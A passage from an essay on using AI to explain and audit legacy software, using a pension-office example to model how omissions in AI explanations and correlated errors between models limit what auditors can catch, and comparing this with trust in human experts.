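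The objection therefore applies more to some kinds of preservation than to others. Where documents already contain the answer, cheap AI search makes costly interviews and courses harder to justify. It also gives organisations more reason to keep their documents, including those nobody has time to read, because a machine may read them later. AI needs these files as evidence, so its ability to recover knowledge does not justify throwing them away.

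### When the auditor sees only the explanation

An organisation that recovers its knowledge through AI may come to depend on AI to check its systems as well. Suppose nobody at a pension office can still read its program, which wrongly reduces the pensions of some widows who remarried. An auditor asks an AI to explain how the program calculates widows' pensions and compares the explanation with the regulations. An accurate explanation would reveal the error. But if the AI leaves out the reduction, or describes what the program should do rather than what it does, the explanation will match the regulations and the auditor will approve a faulty program.

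Let e be the chance that the explanation reveals the fault and h the chance that the auditor then recognises it. The chance of catching the fault is

e × h

If e is 0.9 and h is 0.8, the auditor catches 72% of such faults. A perfect auditor would catch 90%. More training can raise h, but an audit based only on the explanation cannot catch a larger share than e.

The auditor can improve on this by testing the explanation against the program. The explanation implies what sum a particular widow should receive, so a clerk can run her case and compare the result. This exposes false statements fairly well but is less useful for finding omissions. If the explanation leaves out remarriage, the clerk has no reason to choose a widow who remarried.

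Rosenbaum tested an early-2026 model's explanations of Medicare's COBOL programs and found that their main fault was omissions. The test is still one of the few public measurements of how completely an AI can explain a large old program.

People are not very good at telling when an AI's explanation is wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people AI answers to test questions, with the models' usual explanations. The participants overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The questions were general, and an experienced maintainer reading about a familiar system might do better, but the pension office in this example has no such maintainers left.

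The office could ask a second AI to explain the program independently. Suppose each AI misses a given fault with probability m, and let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. Then the chance that both miss it is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two AIs each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, only 1% of faults are missed by both. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and with a correlation of 1 the second AI catches nothing the first missed.

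Real models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

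This measure differs slightly from r because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. It also comes from test questions and older models, so it cannot supply a value of r for the pension office. But it points to a danger for auditors, who would naturally take agreement between two AIs as confirmation. Models trained on much the same text may agree because they have learned the same mistake. A hand calculation from the regulations is slower, but much less likely to go wrong in the same way as the AI.

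### Experts whom nobody could check

A defender of AI could reply that people have always relied on experts they could not check. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, and few passengers can tell whether a pilot has set the altimeter correctly. The pension office's managers probably never understood their program either. They trusted the programmers, and they might be no worse off trusting an AI instead.

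The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this kind of trust in *Experts* (2001). A layperson who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still consider the expert's track record and possible bias, the views of other experts, and the judgement of those who award qualifications. Goldman also warned that agreement among experts means little if they all follow the same leader, and asking a second AI raises the same problem.

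AI may do better than people on track record, because a model can answer 10,000 test questions in a day, while a surgeon may need years to build one. This could justify more trust in an AI than in most human experts for work whose faults soon become visible. A long record is much less reassuring for work like the healthcare practice's backups, which seemed to be in order because nobody had tried to use them.

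Trust in human experts has also failed when nobody independent could examine their work. The subpostmasters had to rely on what Fujitsu and the Post Office told them about Horizon. Surgical patients also lack the expertise to judge the work themselves, but they are better protected because other surgeons can examine a bad operation and testify about it. The reply is therefore right that most people need not understand a system themselves, but only as long as somebody outside the system understands it.

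The recoveries of 2026 had such people. Valsorda could reproduce the seeds, Tomokiyo could judge the Napoleonic letter, and Garlapati knew how to test the Indus reading. AI is making some of this expertise less rewarding to acquire. The hobbyist site decomp.dev, where people tracked their progress in rebuilding games, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The Straits Times reports that Tomokiyo had "mixed feelings" about seeing difficult ciphers solved easily, and that a fellow code-breaker had told him, "I feel useless." If code-breakers like these give up, amateurs will have fewer people to check their solutions.
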